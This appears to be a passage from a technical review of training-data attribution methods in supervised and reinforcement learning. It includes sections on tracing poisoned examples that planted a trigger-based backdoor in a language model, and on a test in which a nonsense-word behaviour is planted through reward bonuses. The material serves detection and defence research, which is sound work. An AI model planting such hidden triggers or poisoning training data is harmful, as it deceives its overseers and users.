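The first 20 percent of TracIn's ranking contained over 80 percent of the wrong labels, while the same share of the rankings from representer weights and influence functions each contained less than half. The network had fitted 99.6 percent of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so the errors left at the end of training carried little information. The inverse Hessian did not make up for this, and it did not help in Yeh and colleagues' earlier test with flipped labels either. For this task, measuring errors throughout training seems to matter more than estimating the effect of a deletion.

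Jørgensen and colleagues used influence on misclassified test images instead of self-influence. They relabelled 20 percent of the nines in MNIST as fours and trained a small network to tell the two digits apart. A single threshold on this influence flagged almost 90 percent of the wrong labels and only 0.4 percent of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, wrong labels also tended to have higher scores. Most nines labelled as fours should also produce large errors, so the MNIST result doesn't show that influence functions are needed to find them.

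The choice of query can matter as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels wrong and measured each training image's effect on 5,000 correctly labelled images. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve; a random ranking scores about 0.20.

| Query | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct images | 0.349 | 0.535 |
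| Raw score of the correct class | 0.602 | 0.421 |
| Margin over the best wrong class | 0.468 | 0.587 |

Two similarity measures that did not use the labels scored 0.216 and 0.197, no better than guessing. Removing the 10 percent of training examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining improved test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the query was the raw class score, but by only 1.1 points when it was the loss.

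A correct but unusual example can also produce a large error, so automatically deleting every example with a large error could remove the model's only data on rare situations.

### Explaining predictions and selecting data

Error scores are least useful for harmful examples that the model has learned well. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in the language model Qwen3-8B by training it to give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Ranking training examples by the size of their loss gradient, which tends to grow with the error, scored 0.115 for finding the poisoned ones, compared with 0.105 for random ranking. The poisoned examples were consistent with one another, so the model could presumably fit them without large errors.

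TracIn scored 0.872 when the query was the model's raw score for the wrong answer. Removing the 10 percent of training examples it ranked highest and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 81 to about 5 percent. With the same query, three other gradient-based methods scored 0.18 to 0.22. Influence can find examples that an error score misses, but the result depends heavily on the method and the query.

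The top examples in an influence ranking may not visibly explain the prediction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for queries that depended on them. The top examples were relevant on average, but they often lacked the fact or construction itself. Such an example may still affect the prediction, for instance by teaching a related pattern, so its score isn't necessarily wrong. But a reader can't assume that a high-ranking example is the source of a fact.

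Keyword search may be better than gradient-based attribution at finding text that states a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BM25, a standard search formula, outperformed gradient-based attribution. But *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate influence rankings, cites evidence that influence methods beat baselines at factual attribution and at filtering out toxic examples. Finding text that states a fact is a different goal from finding text that influences the model, because a sentence can state a fact without affecting the model much, particularly if many other sentences state it too.

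The evidence on selecting training data is also mixed. *Influcoder* cites earlier work in which influence-based selection helped fine-tune language models, and a later study in which a method that uses the network's internal activations and needs less computation did better at larger scales. Deng and colleagues found that selecting examples during training by their estimated effect over the next few steps often matched or beat selection based on the whole run. The best number of steps to look ahead increased as the learning rate fell, because the approximation stayed accurate for longer.

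## Choosing, deleting and tracing an agent's experience

An agent that stores its transitions in a replay buffer needs a rule for choosing which ones to train on next. Most rules use prediction error, which takes almost no extra computation because every update already calculates it.

### Replaying the largest errors

Schaul and colleagues used an artificial problem to test how much an ideal priority could help. The agent gets a reward only after choosing the right action n times in a row, and any wrong action ends the episode. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the buffer holds one success among many similar failures. A program told in advance how much each update would reduce the total error learned exponentially faster than one that replayed transitions at random.

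Real agents lack that knowledge, so they use the size of the TD error instead. This is reasonable because one step of learning changes each estimate in proportion to the error times a similarity, so a transition with no error changes no estimates at that moment. The priority leaves out the similarity, so it doesn't depend on which estimates the update would change.

Always replaying the transition with the largest error would cause problems. The program recalculates an error only when it replays the transition, so a transition that starts with a small error may never come up again. The agent would also train on a narrow set of transitions and could overfit to them. Schaul and colleagues therefore choose transitions at random, with probability

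P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The priority pᵢ is either |δᵢ| plus a small constant, or 1 divided by the transition's rank when transitions are sorted by |δ|. The exponent α controls how strongly the priorities affect sampling, and at α = 0 every transition is equally likely to be sampled.

Uneven sampling biases the estimates. To compensate, the program multiplies each update by

wᵢ = (1/(N P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. These are the "importance-sampling weights" mentioned at the start. The compensation is complete at β = 1. The program raises β to 1 gradually, because the researchers expected a small bias to matter little until the estimates were close to their final values.

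State P from earlier, with nine returns of 0 and one of 1, shows both the bias and a more serious weakness. With α = 1 and no correction, the estimate v settles where (1 − v)² = 9v², which gives 0.25 instead of the average return of 0.1. The full correction restores 0.1, but the agent then spends half its replays on the return of 1, even though more replay cannot improve the estimate.

Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that TD error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy. They tried using how much a transition's error had fallen since its last replay, which would be near zero for pure noise. This did no better than TD error in preliminary experiments, possibly because their test environments were nearly deterministic.

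Prioritized replay worked well on Atari games. The rank-based version improved the score of DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, on 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48 to 106 percent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. For a stronger agent, Double DQN, the version based on the size of the TD error, |δ|, raised the median over 57 games from 111 to 128 percent. Learning was about twice as fast overall. The agents clipped all rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, which also limited the damage from noise.

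A zero error can also be misleading, as it was for the links from S to X in the TD log. If the value of X changes, those links now have errors, but their stored priorities stay the same until the program replays them. Schaul and colleagues suggest raising a transition's priority when the value of the state it led to has just changed a lot.

### Allowing for noise

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, base the priority on how much an observation could reduce the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent's belief about a value is a Gaussian with variance E, and an observation of that value has noise with variance A. After the observation, the variance of the belief is EA/(E + A). The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so the observation reduces the entropy by

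½ log(1 + E/A)

This reduction is the new priority. E is the epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and A is the aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains no matter how much the agent learns.

The agent estimates E and A with an ensemble of ten predictors, each of which learns a whole distribution of returns. A is the variance of their average distribution. E is the disagreement among the predictors plus the squared gap between their average prediction and the transition's target. That gap contains noise, so E stays above zero in a noisy state even after the agent has learned the state's value. Dividing E by A stops the noise from giving such states extra priority.

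The formula still favors rare outcomes within one state. At P, once the predictors agree on the right distribution, A is 0.09. The squared gap is 0.81 for the return of 1 and 0.01 for each return of 0, so the priorities are 1.15 and 0.053. If replay were strictly proportional to priority, the return of 1 would get 71 percent of the replays, compared with 50 percent if the TD error set the priority.

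The experiments mainly compared sources with different amounts of noise, where the formula should help. In one, the agent estimated the average reward of each of five options with the same average but different amounts of noise. Prioritizing by TD error made it replay the noisiest option too often. The new priority gave more accurate estimates, about as good as those from prioritizing by each estimate's true error, which only the designer of the task could know.

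In a maze with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, replay prioritized by TD error concentrated on the squares with random rewards. The agent still learned faster than with uniform replay, but it learned fastest with the new priority.

On 57 Atari games, the new agent had a higher median score than every comparison agent. One comparison agent was the same ensemble with TD error as its priority, so the ensemble alone does not explain the gain. The new agent improved greatly on some games, such as Asterix, but did worse on others, including Breakout. Each result is an average of three runs.

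### Deleting stored experience

We can't tell from the number of times an agent replays a transition what it would have learned without that transition. To find out directly, we have to retrain the agent with the transition removed. If an agent trains for a million steps and stores one transition at each, doing this for every transition takes a trillion steps.

Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, avoid the retraining by reserving part of the network for each deletion in advance. Their method, PIToD, works as follows:

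1. Give each stored experience a random mask that switches off about half of the network.
2. When the agent trains on that experience, use only the half that remains on.
3. To estimate the effect of deleting the experience, switch to the other half and measure how the agent performs.

The other half of the network is never trained on the experience itself. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that this half is unaffected by the experience, but they have to assume that no other experience has much effect on the half used in training. This cannot be strictly true when very many experiences share one network. An experience can also affect the other half indirectly, by changing the value estimates used as targets for other experiences.

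The accuracy checks used four simulated bodies learning to move: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. If the masks work, the squared TD error on an experience should be larger in the half that did not train on it. This was true of more than 90 percent of experiences in all four tasks. A similar check for the policy succeeded for more than 70 percent of experiences in Hopper and more than 90 percent in Humanoid, compared with half by guessing. These checks cover only the direction of an experience's effect on its own error or action, and they do not compare the estimates with actual retraining.

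For groups of 5,000 experiences in Humanoid, PIToD's estimates took about 39 hours, while the researchers calculated that retraining would have taken over 460 days. In that time, PIToD can identify a harmful group, but someone still has to find the harmful experiences within it.

The researchers also used PIToD to repair agents. They found the group of experiences with the most harmful influence and kept only the half of the network that had not trained on it. They ran each task ten times and reported the two worst runs. In Hopper, the average return of those runs rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. In Humanoid, a measure of the error in the Q estimates fell from about 30 to about 20. Some of the experiences that lowered returns showed the body stumbling or falling, and those that worsened the Q estimates tended to be old.

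The repair tries the half-network for every group and keeps the one that performs best. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing the best of many half-networks, regardless of which data each had missed. Comparing the repair with the best of the same number of random half-networks would help show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

### Records that shape the next batch

PIToD estimates the effect of deleting an experience from the buffer while the buffer's other contents stay the same. But if the experience had been missing from the start, the agent would have followed a slightly different policy and stored different experiences afterwards. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying one round of training at a time.

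Their agents use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly collects a batch of records with the current policy and then updates the policy on that batch. The data are fixed within each round, so an ordinary attribution method applies, and the researchers chose TracIn.

Each record includes an advantage estimate Â, which measures how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. PPO usually calculates it as a discounted sum of TD errors. At the start of a round, record i affects the log-probability of taking action a in state s in proportion to

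Âᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)·∇log π(a|s)

where π is the policy. This is again an error times a similarity. For effects on performance rather than on a single action, Hu and colleagues replace log π(a|s) with the average of log π(a|s)Â over the batch, a substitute for the expected return.

Both factors were visible when a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came from situations like the one in question. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and were largely noise.

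The most harmful records tended to have the wrong advantage. In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, these records included moves towards the goal with negative advantages and moves away from it with positive ones. Hu and colleagues therefore drop some of the records with negative influence before each update. Across six tasks, this filtering matched the performance of standard PPO in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. Dropping a similar number of records at random did worse than standard PPO.

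Dropping every record with negative influence was often not the best choice, as expected when the effect of removing records together differs from the sum of their individual influences. The best share to drop ranged from 6.25 to 50 percent of those records, and the researchers reported results for the best share in each task. Someone working on a new task would first have to find the best share for it.

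They also compared influence with prediction error. Their TD-error heuristic ranks the records in each batch by |δ| and trains more often on those with the largest values, as in prioritized replay. In FrozenLake, the agent learned almost as fast with this heuristic as with influence-based filtering, and both were faster than standard PPO. In LunarLander, a harder task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the agent learned more slowly with the heuristic than with standard PPO, and results varied more between runs, while filtering still helped.

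Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and variety of the data. Prioritized replay was designed for a large buffer of varied experience, whereas PPO trains on small, fresh batches, where noise makes up more of the TD error. Another reason may be that a large error can mean either that a record is informative or that its target is wrong, and the heuristic replays the record more in both cases. Influence has a sign, so filtering by it can remove a record that pushes the policy the wrong way.

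The comparison is uneven because filtering discards records, while the heuristic only changes how often the agent uses them. It also covers only two tasks, with three runs of each method. A fairer test would discard the same number of records under both scores.

Another heuristic deleted records whose advantage had the opposite sign from an average over repeated visits, starting with the largest discrepancies. It nearly matched influence-based filtering in FrozenLake, where the agent visits each state many times. In MiniGrid, a larger navigation task with few repeated visits, it did worse than standard PPO. An error score can evidently find harmful records if the errors are estimated accurately, but the agent may not have enough data to do that.

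### Effects across several rounds

A record that looks harmful within its own round can be useful later. In one of *RL-IF*'s LunarLander examples, a record that helps to stabilise the craft has negative influence at first and positive influence after several more rounds. Scores based on one round also tend to overrate records from late in an episode.

*RL-IF* measures the effect of removing a record from one update and then continuing the training, including any change in the data the agent collects. To estimate this without retraining, it tracks the shift Δ in the parameters when the record's weight falls slightly. The shift begins as the learning rate times the record's loss gradient, divided by the batch size. Each update in a later round changes it to

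(I − ηH)Δ + BΔ₀

where H is the average Hessian of the loss over the batch, and Δ₀ is the shift in the policy that collected the current data. The first term is the optimization effect, and its factor I − ηH is the one from unrolled differentiation. The second term is the sampling effect. The matrix B combines each new record's loss gradient with the rate at which that record's probability changes with the policy.

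The researchers tested the scores by removing groups of records and retraining for two rounds, with the altered policy collecting new data. The table gives the rank correlation between each group's total score and the actual effect of its removal on a substitute for the return.

| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
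| Both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including later updates helped, but even the best scores ranked the groups only slightly better than chance. Adding the sampling effect made almost no difference. The paper proves that the sampling effect stays small relative to the optimization effect under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks quickly enough, but this need not hold in general.

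The measured sampling effect may also be too small because, in practice, the program uses only the change in the probability of each action in the recorded states. It omits the effect of a new policy leading the agent to different states.

The optimization effect alone was enough for a useful filter. The agent trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds, removes the most harmful ones and repeats the training without them. The table compares this method with filtering one round at a time. It shows the data and computing time each needs to reach the same performance levels as standard PPO, whose own data and computing time are both set to 100.

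| Task | Data, one round | Data, several rounds | Time, one round | Time, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

Filtering over several rounds needed the least data in every task, but it trains twice on each window of rounds and was slower than standard PPO in Ant and FrozenLake. A filter can be useful even when its scores correlate weakly with the results of retraining, because removing many records can help if the harmful ones outnumber the helpful ones or have larger effects.

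### What a recorded log leaves out

Rege distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened if a record had counted for less. *Replay* keeps all later data fixed and changes only what the agent learned from them. *Intervention* lets the altered agent collect new data. The effect of an intervention equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the change in the data the agent would collect.

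In general, no amount of information from replay can determine that correction. Rege proves this with a two-round example. In the first round, the agent always sees the same record. The agent's parameter θ is 0 if the record has its normal weight and ε if the weight is 1 + ε. In the second round, the agent observes 1 with probability σ(κθ) and 0 otherwise, where σ is the logistic function and κ is a property of the environment. The final value is this second observation.

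At normal weight, θ is 0 and both outcomes have probability one half, whatever κ is. For any fixed log, changing the weight doesn't affect the final value, which is still the recorded outcome. But if the agent collects the second outcome again, the expected final value changes at the rate κ/4 with respect to the weight, so the first record's influence is +1 in an environment with κ = 4 and −1 in one with κ = −4. Both environments produce the same distribution of logs and the same replay results, so no analysis of the logs and replays can distinguish them.

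If the agent affects later data only through its choice of actions, the correction can be calculated by reweighting the logs with sampling ratios, using the altered policy in place of the evaluation policy. This requires knowing the agent's update rule and action probabilities, and the original policy must have some chance of taking any action the altered policy might take. As in off-policy evaluation, the estimates can be very noisy for long runs.

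Replay can even give the wrong sign. In Rege's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms and adjusts p, its probability of choosing arm 1, after each reward. The adjustment is inversely proportional to the probability of the arm it chose. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, arm 0 gives the same reward with probability 0.95, and a reward from arm 1 has just raised p from 0.25 to 0.5. With a learning rate of 2 in the second round, a reward from arm 1 raises p to 0.98, and a reward from arm 0 lowers it to 0.02.

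The next choice therefore almost determines the final policy. More weight on the first reward makes the agent more likely to choose arm 1 again, so under intervention the first-order influence on the final p is +0.246. On a fixed log, the next choice can't change. A slightly higher p then makes the next reward count for less if it comes from arm 1 and for more if it comes from arm 0, and the average influence is −0.012.

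Such reversals require large updates. Rege proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy keeps a reasonable chance of choosing each action. A compromise is to let the data respond for a limited number of rounds and then hold them fixed. The error comes only from the later rounds, and Rege bounds it. Methods that study a recent batch can be seen as approximations of this kind.

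### A planted behaviour in a language model

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also learn from answers they have just written. Filtering these answers by influence can speed up training. Hu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text and dropped about half of its answers in each round. Their method reached a better result than standard PPO in about a quarter of the time. In a similar test, *RL-IF* reports that filtering over several rounds reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as filtering one round at a time.

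Improving a model by removing data is easier than finding the data that caused one particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test in which the cause is known. A rollout here is one answer that the model writes during training. The planted behaviour was writing the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another, "frobnitz".

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first learned the link weakly from ten written examples. It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the answers earned a bonus if they contained the planted word. Attribution should find the answers that received this bonus.

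These answers appear to cause the behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment, with the bonus available throughout training, Nautiyal removed the boosted answers and retrained. The share of test prompts that produced the planted word fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random had no effect.

The next table compares several scores for finding the boosted answers in the main experiment. Each score ranked all the answers. If k answers were boosted, the figure is the share of the top k that were boosted. "Similarity to the behaviour" is the cosine between the gradient from training and the gradient for producing the planted word.

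| Score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Similarity and TracIn are less impressive than they first look when compared with gradient size, which contains no information about the behaviour in question. Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and it matched or beat the best targeted score in two of the three runs.

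This happened because GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so steps with boosted answers had larger gradients. The scores therefore distinguished steps that had trained the model from steps that hadn't. Among the steps that had trained it, every score was within about 0.03 of chance.

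The program recorded one gradient per step and assigned it to every answer in that step, so the gradient scores could hardly have done better. Nautiyal therefore also computed a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers from a saved version of the model. By then, 82 to 93 percent of answers contained the planted word, so the model gave answers without it a low probability. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of an answer's words, identified answers with the planted word at least as well as any gradient score.

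After a correction for fluency, the results varied between runs. The table shows the AUC for ranking answers that contain the planted word above other answers from the same group.

| Score, corrected for fluency | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Even these differences were unstable. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the same model in the second run, the AUC for similarity fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly different from chance. The usual confidence intervals don't capture this variation, because they are computed by resampling a single set of answers.

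In all three runs, the gradient from the planted word alone had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.11 and 0.30, with a target built from real answers that contained the word. For a target with the word placed artificially at the start of a reply, the cosines were close to zero or negative. Attribution to individual words may therefore work better than attribution to whole answers, at least for a behaviour that consists of a single word.

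### Testing a claimed cause

Gradient size was almost useless in Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, but in Nautiyal's experiment the planted reward itself produced large gradients. How well this shortcut works depends on how the training data arose, so a control based on gradient size is necessary even if it would have failed on another dataset.

BehaviorTrace shows that a ranking far better than chance is weak evidence that the score behind it identifies a cause. The ranking should also beat scores that contain no information about the behaviour, such as gradient size and fluency, in several training runs. BehaviorTrace covers one small model and one planted word, so it doesn't show that attribution fails for reinforcement learning in general.

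Removal is a more direct test. A researcher can delete the top-ranked records, let the agent retrain and collect new data, and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of records chosen at random or by gradient size. The filtering experiments come close to this test, showing that deleting low-scoring records as a group improves performance, and most include a random control. They did not compare influence with gradient size or test whether a particular record caused a particular action or value.

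The test may be impractical for a single record. Nautiyal measured the planted behaviour with 20 prompts, so the measured rate can change only in steps of 0.05. Three runs with identical settings ended with rates of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. Removing one answer among thousands would probably change the rate by much less than these runs differed, and detecting the change would take a very large number of training runs.
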